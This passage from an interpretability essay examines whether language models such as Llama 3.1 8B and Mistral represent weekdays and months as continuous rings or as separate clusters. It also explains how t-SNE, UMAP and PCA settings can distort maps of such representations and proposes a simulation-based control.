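so each small step in the model is $\sqrt{2c}$ times as long as the matching step in the concept. Adding up small steps shows that distances along the curve are proportional to distances within the concept, however much the curve bends. The bends may be useful in themselves. A model's layers rely heavily on linear operations, and those can read more functions of a value from a curve that weaves through several dimensions than from a flat arc.

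The bends are real in at least one well-known case. Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral's weekday and month features in three dimensions and found that the circles also rise and fall along the third component, which a flat projection hides. GPT-2's years of the twentieth century are a stronger example of how a flat projection can mislead. Engels and colleagues had counted the years among their circular representations based on such a projection, but in three dimensions Modell and colleagues saw a bending curve, consistent with an open timeline.

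Distances along that curve did not match the number of years between points. They matched much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when Modell and colleagues measured time as the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Modell and colleagues chose this scale after the plain one had failed, so the match is suggestive but was not predicted in advance.

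To measure distances along a curve, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and followed the links. This part of their evidence shares a weakness with t-SNE and UMAP. They warn that a few false links can cause enormous errors, and that one often has to remove links by hand to get reasonable distances. Doing so requires some idea of the right shape in advance.

The theory takes the concept's distances as given and doesn't explain how a model learns them. Other work, cited in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), traces the weekday arrangement to the statistics of the training text. If so, the circle could form because of which words occur together, whether or not any later layer uses its shape.

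### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues noticed that the weekday activations sit at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". Activations for the early phrases shifted towards Sunday and those for the late phrases towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

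Wurgaft and colleagues made a more ambitious case for the curve as a whole. At layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the activations for each answer to questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and drew a smooth curve through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output, treating each set of probabilities for the seven days as a point in space. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. The weekday figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the distance between two points on a loop of seven fairly evenly spaced days depends almost entirely on how many days separate them. Any two such loops with the days in the same order will therefore have a correlation close to 1.

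Their steering experiments are more informative. They moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the most likely answer went from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days. Following the curve also kept the outputs closer to those the model produces without interference. One measure of total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line for weekdays, and 0.36 and 1.09 for months. They then searched for activations that would make the output follow its own curve. The resulting paths resembled the activation curve ($R^2$ of 0.77 for weekdays, against 0.42 for a straight line).

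These results show that the arrangement of the days matters for steering, but they don't require the points between the days to mean anything. The fitted curve runs through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so steering along it from Monday to Thursday has to pass through both. Seven separate states joined by arbitrary paths would also give the right order.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Diksha Gupta, Rieke Fruengel and Stefan Heimersheim directly tested the stretches between the days. They built the curve in the same way, but changed the activation at layer 2, at the weekday's own token, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." As they moved around the ring at constant speed, the output now changed in steps, barely changing near each day and changing quickly in between. They also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28, at points inside, on and outside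 the ring. In Llama 3.1 8B, this sensitivity was low in seven regions, one for each day, which stretched outwards from the centre like spokes.

The strength of this pattern depends on the direction of the change and on the model. The table shows the ratio of each model's sensitivity between the days to its sensitivity at the days.

| Model | Changes along the ring | All directions together |
|---|---|---|
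| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral the contrast along the ring is large. In GPT-2 XL it is modest, and in other directions it practically disappears.

Gupta and colleagues' results differ from the smooth steering that Wurgaft and colleagues found mainly because the two groups intervened at different points in the network. On the same kind of arithmetic question, Gupta and colleagues also found a smooth response when they steered the answer at layer 28, but a stepped one when they steered the weekday at layer 2. Few layers remain after layer 28, so a smooth change there passes almost directly into the output. After layer 2, the rest of the network can move an intermediate activation towards one day or the other. The two groups' measurements are compatible, but smoothness near the output is weak evidence that the model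 itself uses intermediate values.

Time of day was the most promising candidate for such values. Gupta and colleagues ran sentences like "It was {time} on {day}" through Llama for 22 clock hours and all seven days. Earlier hours shifted a weekday towards the day before and later hours towards the day after, as Engels and colleagues had seen. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the hours filled the ring evenly, midnight and noon would be about 26 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring.

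Llama also showed no sign of using the small shift. For sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering up to halfway to the next or previous day moved the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. A change of the same size in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early phrases, moved the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama therefore represents the time of day at the weekday's token, but not along the ring.

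Prompts that express doubt between two days don't fill the gaps either. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts ranging from certainty about one day to an even split, such as "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday". As the split became more even, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke. For days two apart, its distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while its angle from the nearest spoke hardly changed (0.19 of a day against 0.22). The same happened with five other ways of expressing doubt, including percentages and odds, although for adjacent days the two groups of points were too close to separate cleanly.

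Results from ordinary web text at first seem to contradict the idea of seven separate states. Gupta and colleagues took tens of thousands of 16-token excerpts that ended in the name of a day. The typical scatter within one day was 0.65 of the ring's radius, and the centres of neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. If the scatter were round and bell-shaped, about a third of the points would lie closer to a neighbouring day's centre than to their own.

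Most of that scatter came from the preceding text. For each excerpt, they swapped in all seven days in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23, which under the same assumption would put only about one point in 200 past the halfway line. The text before the day moves the whole ring sideways without changing the order or orientation of the days. However, they did this subtraction themselves, and the experiment doesn't show whether Llama's later layers correct for the shift in the same way.

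In the Mistral features that Engels and colleagues found, some words do fall in the gaps, such as "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. The web excerpts were a poor test for such words because they ended in day names, with other capitalized words only as a control. A word that covers two neighbouring days could land between them even if the model doesn't represent any moment between those days.

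Gupta and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. Low sensitivity is only a plausible sign that an activation is of a kind the model normally produces, and its causes need more work. The names of the days among the possible next words account for a substantial part of the sevenfold pattern, although a weaker version remained when they excluded those words. The high sensitivity between the days could also depend on how they drew the curve. The week has only seven values, so it is especially likely to show separate states, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. Modell and colleagues found loops of colours and of the 365 dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, with far smaller gaps than the week has. They did not intervene on either loop, so it remains unknown whether a model uses the positions between the points.

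## What a t-SNE or UMAP map of weekdays or months can show

Suppose someone runs several hundred sentences with day names through a language model, maps the activations with t-SNE or UMAP, and colours the points by day. At least three arrangements could lie behind the picture:

- a continuous ring, where activations also fill the stretches between one day and the next;
- seven tight clusters in a ring with nothing between them, which is how *Spokes, not a Ring* interprets the weekday activations of Llama 3.1 8B;
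- seven equidistant clusters, where no day is closer to one day than to another. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* suggests dog breeds as a concept that a model might store this way.

The table gives the map to expect from each arrangement. These predictions, and all figures below without a named source, are calculations from the algorithms' formulas and default settings, not experimental results.

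| Method | Continuous ring | Seven clusters in a ring | Seven equidistant clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Filled ring | Clumps in calendar order | Clumps in an order set by chance |
| t-SNE, 200 prompts a day, PCA start | Closed ring | Islands in calendar order | Islands in an order set by chance |
| t-SNE, 200 prompts a day, random start | Ring, perhaps knotted or open | Islands in an order set by chance | Islands in an order set by chance |
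| t-SNE, 20 prompts a day, PCA start | Closed ring | Clumps in a ring | Clumps, probably six around a seventh |
| UMAP, default settings | Closed ring | Seven pieces, usually in calendar order | Seven pieces in an order set by chance |

### Two hundred prompts a day, or twenty

At perplexity 30, t-SNE uses each point's 90 nearest neighbours. With 200 prompts for each weekday, all 90 can come from the same day if the days form tight clusters. Nothing then pulls Monday's points towards Tuesday's. Each day contracts into an island, the islands repel each other, and their order on the page comes from the starting layout.

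*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) proves that t-SNE shrinks round, well-separated clusters and keeps their centres apart. The proof applies whether the clusters form a ring or are equidistant, and it doesn't determine where each one will land in the map. If constants are ignored, a dataset with seven clusters needs at least roughly 400,000 points before any exaggeration factor meets the proof's conditions.

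With 20 prompts for each day of the week, only 19 other points share a point's day, so at least 71 of its 90 neighbours come from other days. If the clusters are tight and lie on a clean ring, about 12% of a point's attraction is to the two adjacent days and almost none is to the other four. The links between adjacent days join the seven clusters into a ring in the neighbour graph, which favours a t-SNE layout in calendar order.

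The change happens well before 200 prompts. With 50 prompts a day, 41 of the 90 neighbours still come from other days. But t-SNE can reach a perplexity of 30 using the 49 other points from the same day, so it narrows its bell curves until the other days hardly count. Days attract each other noticeably only when the number of prompts per day is close to the perplexity or below it. Two researchers using the same model and settings could therefore get different maps, with a ring for one and scattered islands for the other, who wrote more prompts per day.

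UMAP separates the days with fewer prompts than t-SNE does. In the current umap-learn, the default of 15 neighbours includes the point itself, as McInnes's *Source code for umap.umap_* shows, which leaves 14 others. With twenty prompts per day, all 14 can come from the same day as the point, and the graph splits into seven pieces.

### Islands from a ring with small gaps

A nearly continuous ring can also produce islands. Suppose the days are 51 degrees apart and each day's 200 points lie evenly along an arc, with an empty gap between arcs. A point at the end of an arc links across the gap only if the gap is shorter than the distance to its farthest neighbour on its own side. For t-SNE at perplexity 30, these links disappear once the gaps exceed about 16 degrees, although the points still cover more than two thirds of the circle. For UMAP with 14 neighbours, the limit is 3.4 degrees.

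The largest gap UMAP can bridge shrinks as the sample grows. With 20 prompts per weekday, it can bridge gaps of about 22 degrees, but with 2,000 it can bridge only about a third of a degree. A researcher who collects more data to see the ring more clearly may instead see it break into separate pieces.

Jeon and colleagues consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding clusters. Even so, a weekday map with seven islands needs careful reading, because the gaps between days in the original data may be nearly as wide as possible or only a few degrees wide. The white space between the islands doesn't show which. *Heavy-tailed kernels reveal a finer cluster structure in t-SNE visualisations* (2019) explains that a heavier tail in the map's similarity curve pushes clusters further apart for the same data, so the width of a gap on the map depends partly on the choice of curve.

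### Where UMAP puts separate pieces

If the neighbour graph is in seven pieces, a UMAP map can still show the days in calendar order. Debian's *File: spectral.py*, an archived source file from umap-learn 0.5.4, contains the code that places more than four pieces in two dimensions. The code averages the data points in each piece, gives each pair of averages at distance $d$ an affinity of $e^{-d^2}$, and arranges the averages by Laplacian eigenmaps. It then lays out each piece separately around its assigned position.

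For seven evenly spaced clusters in a ring, this gives a regular heptagon in calendar order. The order reflects how the day averages are arranged, but the neighbour graph contributed only the division into days. The map is therefore not evidence that local links close into a ring.

The procedure also depends on the units of the activations. In Llama, the angle between adjacent days varies from about 44 to 60 degrees. On a ring of radius 1, the closest pair of adjacent days then has an affinity about 1.5 times that of the furthest pair. Multiplying every activation by 10 raises this ratio to about $3 \times 10^{18}$. The weakest connections become negligible, and the starting layout is likely to pile several days together. Beyond a distance of about 27, every affinity rounds to zero. The same multiplication only enlarges PCA's picture, and it doesn't change t-SNE's similarities or UMAP's neighbour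 graph. Dividing the activations by the typical distance between day averages avoids the problem.

With four pieces or fewer, each piece's starting position depends only on the order in which the pieces first appear in the file. UMAP puts the first at (1, 0), the second at (0, 1), the third at (−1, 0) and the fourth at (0, −1). Suppose a file lists sentences about spring, then summer, autumn and winter, and each season forms a separate piece. UMAP will start from a perfect ring of seasons in calendar order, even if the model represents the seasons as four equidistant clusters. Because the pieces don't attract one another, the final map may well keep that order. Shuffling the rows of the file exposes the error.

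Raising n_neighbors does not always reconnect the days. McInnes's UMAP code deletes any link whose weight is below the strongest weight divided by the number of optimization rounds, which is 500 by default for up to 10,000 points. With 20 prompts for each day in 50 dimensions, a scatter of 0.1 ring radii in every coordinate, and n_neighbors set to 50, links between adjacent days on a plain ring have a weight of about 0.01, above the cut-off of 0.002. If each day also differs from the others in directions outside the ring, the weight can fall far below the cut-off, and the map then splits into seven pieces again.

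Another option is to repair the graph. umap-learn's *Improving the Separation Between Similar Classes Using a Mutual k-NN Graph* describes better clustering from graphs with an added minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the points. A tree has no loops, so on its own it would join seven clusters in a ring with six connections and leave one side open.

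### Days that are nearly equidistant

Real day vectors probably differ in more ways than their position on a ring. Saturday has associations with sport and leisure that have little to do with being between Friday and Sunday. To see the effect, put seven days on a circle of radius 1 and give each day an extra component of length 2 in a direction of its own, perpendicular to the circle and to the other days' directions. For two different days, the extra components add $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$ to the squared distance:

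| Days apart | Distance on the circle alone | Distance with the extra components |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 3.44 |

The farthest days are now only 16% further apart than the nearest, so the days look almost equidistant. PCA still shows the ring. Across the seven averages, the extra components have a variance of $4/7 \approx 0.57$ in each of six perpendicular directions. The circle adds 0.5 to two of these, bringing each to 1.07. PCA therefore picks the two directions that form the ring and draws a regular heptagon. This difference in variance shrinks as the extra components get longer. At length 10, the ring's directions have only 3.5% more variance than the rest, and random scatter could easily hide them.

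t-SNE has more difficulty, for a reason that is easy to miss. It ignores a constant added to every squared distance, which helped it draw the noisy 50-dimensional circle of Damrich and colleagues. With weekdays, however, the extra 8 applies only to pairs from different days. Two Monday sentences share Monday's extra component, so it makes no difference to the distance between them. The constant no longer cancels, and every day becomes more isolated.

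How much this matters again depends on the number of prompts. With 200 prompts for each day and a perplexity of 30, there is no attraction between days, with or without the extra components. With 20 prompts for each day, the extra components barely change the total attraction between days, but more of it is between days that are not adjacent. The next table compares a ring of seven days with a layout of six days around a seventh. It treats each day as a compact clump and gives the difference in t-SNE's loss when each layout is at the size that minimizes its loss.

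| Arrangement in the data | Pull to the two adjacent days | Pull to the other four days | Loss of the ring layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters on a plain ring | 12% | under 0.1% | 0.04 lower |
| Ring plus extra components of length 2 | 7% | 3% | 0.02 lower |
| Equidistant clusters | 3% | 7% | 0.01 higher |

Seven equidistant weekday clusters have no accurate flat map, because at most three points in a plane can all be the same distance apart. *Heavy-tailed kernels reveal a finer cluster structure in t-SNE visualisations* considers an idealised case of two clusters, with one distance for all pairs within a cluster and another for all pairs between clusters. In that case, t-SNE can bring the loss to zero by matching just two similarities. With seven clusters it has to compromise, and a layout with one day in the middle is slightly better than a ring.

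The differences in the last column are small, so a poor initialization or uneven scatter could determine the layout. Because the days are nearly equidistant, t-SNE might arrange them in a ring, swap two of them or put one in the middle. The data may therefore contain a circle even if a t-SNE or UMAP map doesn't show one, and PCA can show the circle clearly in the same activations.

Using labels to look for a ring has the opposite problem, because it can produce a ring that isn't in the data. Seven equidistant points span six dimensions. A linear map from six dimensions plus a constant has seven free numbers for each output coordinate, which is enough to place seven points anywhere. It can therefore arrange equidistant days in a perfect ring in either calendar or alphabetical order. If a researcher fits a map to the calendar angles of the days, a ring in the result is little evidence of calendar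 structure unless a fit to alphabetical order does clearly worse on new sentences.

### The odds of calendar order

If chance alone set the order around the ring, the odds against calendar order would be one in 360 for weekdays and one in nearly 20 million for months:

$$\frac{(7-1)!}{2} = 360, \qquad \frac{(12-1)!}{2} = 19{,}958{,}400.$$

These odds are for a single map and require the exact order. With 25 independent random arrangements, there is a 6.7% chance that at least one puts the weekdays in order. For months, the same number of attempts gives only about one chance in 800,000. Accepting one swap of adjacent days raises the chance for a single weekday map from 0.3% to 2.2%.

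Comparison with a completely random order is also too weak a test, because a model might group months by season without representing them any more finely. If the four seasons are already in order and the three months within each are in random order, the probability of calendar order is 1 in $6^4 = 1{,}296$. For weekdays, if the model keeps only Saturday and Sunday together and the order is otherwise random, the probability is 1 in 120.

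Even so, calendar order is substantial evidence against equidistant clusters. It doesn't distinguish a continuous ring from seven separate clusters arranged in a ring, because both would produce the same order. It also doesn't show that the ring is closed, since days along an open arc from Monday to Sunday, bent into a C, would also appear in calendar order.

*Spokes, not a Ring* tests the order of the days without a map, by finding the shortest closed tour through the seven day averages in the full activation space. This test does not depend on a starting layout or perplexity. For every ring that Gupta and colleagues fitted, the shortest tour followed the calendar. In one experiment they repeated the fit at every layer of Llama from 2 to 28, and the order held throughout, though the 27 layers are not independent tests because each layer revises the vectors from the one before. The test would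 also work on the nearly equidistant days above, where the calendar tour has a length of 20.7 and a tour that always skips one day has a length of 22.6. With enough prompts, the averages should be precise enough to tell the two tours apart.

### Sentences that matter more than days

Prompts usually come from templates. *Spokes, not a Ring* uses 20 sentences in its main sensitivity tests, each with all seven days, for 140 prompts. If the sentence changes the activation more than the day does, the nearest neighbours of "On Monday, she missed her train" are the same sentence with other days. For example, if the weekdays form a ring of radius 1, each sentence might add a component perpendicular to the ring and to the other sentences' components. Once those components are longer than about 1.4, the six versions with other days are all closer to the Monday prompt than any other sentence about Monday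 is. A map would then tend to group the points by sentence, perhaps with a small heptagon inside each group.

Time of day has a similar effect on the starting layout. For prompts such as "It was 9am on Monday", Gupta and colleagues found clock time along the first principal component, which explained 19.5% of the variance. The weekday ring was in the second and third components, which explained 13.5% and 11.5%. A standard PCA start for a two-dimensional map keeps only the first two components, so it would show clock time on one axis and a flattened ring on the other. Days from opposite sides of the ring would start on top of each other. Starting t-SNE from the second and third components would restore the ring, but choosing them requires already knowing the ring is there.

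Subtracting each sentence's average over its seven weekday versions is a better remedy, since it removes everything those versions share. The subtraction can't create calendar order by itself, because it moves all seven days by the same vector. In natural text, it reduced the scatter within each day to about a third of its original size.

### Numbers wind around a torus

A map of numbers is harder to read than one of weekdays, because the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted has several periods at once. Take the numbers from 0 to 99 and give them two circles of radius 1, one with a period of 100 and the other with a period of 10. As the number rises from 0 to 99, the point goes once around the first circle and ten times around the second, so the curve winds around a torus. Two numbers that differ by $k$ have a squared distance of

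$$4 - 2\cos\frac{2\pi k}{100} - 2\cos\frac{2\pi k}{10}.$$

For $k = 1$ this is 0.386, and for $k = 10$ it is 0.382, so 47 is slightly closer to 37 and 57 than to 46 and 48. A neighbour graph links each number to the numbers 1 and 10 away, and these links form a grid over the whole torus. No flat map can preserve that grid, so a torn or folded map of numbers is weak evidence against the helix.

Adding circles with periods of 5 and 2 at the same strength makes each number's nine nearest neighbours the nine others with the same last digit. A step of 10 is a whole number of turns on both new circles, so it adds no distance there, while a step of 1 adds 5.4 to the squared distance. With nine neighbours or fewer, the graph splits into ten pieces, one per digit, and a map would show ten groups. Someone expecting a number line or a single ring would take this for a failure. At perplexity 30, t-SNE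 uses 90 neighbours, which is nearly all of the 100 numbers. In a real model the circles have unequal strengths and there is also a straight-line component, so the outcome depends on their relative strengths, which a researcher should measure before drawing the map.

GPT-2's position vectors, the learned vectors that mark each token's position in the text, may be an easier test. "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" cites earlier work by Yedidia that found that these vectors lie on a helix. The model has one fixed vector per position, so there are no templates to subtract and no clusters of repeated prompts.

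### A matched control

The calculations above rely on tidy geometry. A researcher with real activations can replace them with simulations that share the sample's actual size, noise and context effects:

1. **Separate the parts.** For each activation, estimate the average for its day, the shift that its sentence adds, and whatever is left over.
2. **Build the rivals.** Replace the seven day averages with new positions. For the continuous ring, spread the points along a closed curve. For clusters in a ring, use seven fixed places on that curve. For equidistant clusters, match the average squared distance between days, which for a ring of radius 1 means placing the clusters 1.53 apart.
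3. **Put the mess back.** Add the real sentence shifts and a random reshuffling of the leftovers, keeping the same number of prompts and the same dimension. Make 99 copies of each rival.
4. **Map everything alike.** Run the real data and every copy through the same software version, with several perplexities and values of n_neighbors, PCA, spectral and random starts, many seeds, and shuffled rows.
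5. **Score the maps.** Record the calendar order, the hole detection score, the widest gap around the ring and the scale at which the loop first closes.
6. **Compare.** For each rival, find where the real map's scores fall among the 99 copies. If a rival is right, the real map has only a 1% chance of exceeding all 99 on a score chosen in advance.

Step 5 includes the last score because the hole detection score can't distinguish a continuous ring from seven clumps. Both arrangements score a perfect 1 when there are no other loops. They differ most clearly in the scale at which the loop first appears. On a ring of radius 1, seven tight clumps produce a loop that appears at a scale of 0.87, when adjacent clumps link up, and disappears at 1.95. The loop of a filled ring appears at a scale close to zero and disappears at 1.73.

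Running the simulations before mapping the real data is useful because if the continuous ring and the seven clusters give the same range of scores at some setting, a real map at that setting can't distinguish them. The simulations should also include a fourth model, a ring with an extra component for each day, because it can look like equidistant clusters in t-SNE while PCA shows a ring.

*Spokes, not a Ring* runs a similar control, but it compares activations directly instead of simulating maps. Gupta and colleagues made seven weekday versions of each web excerpt, which provide the sentence shifts needed for step 1. Their code is also public, so the main remaining work is to build the rival arrangements and draw the maps.
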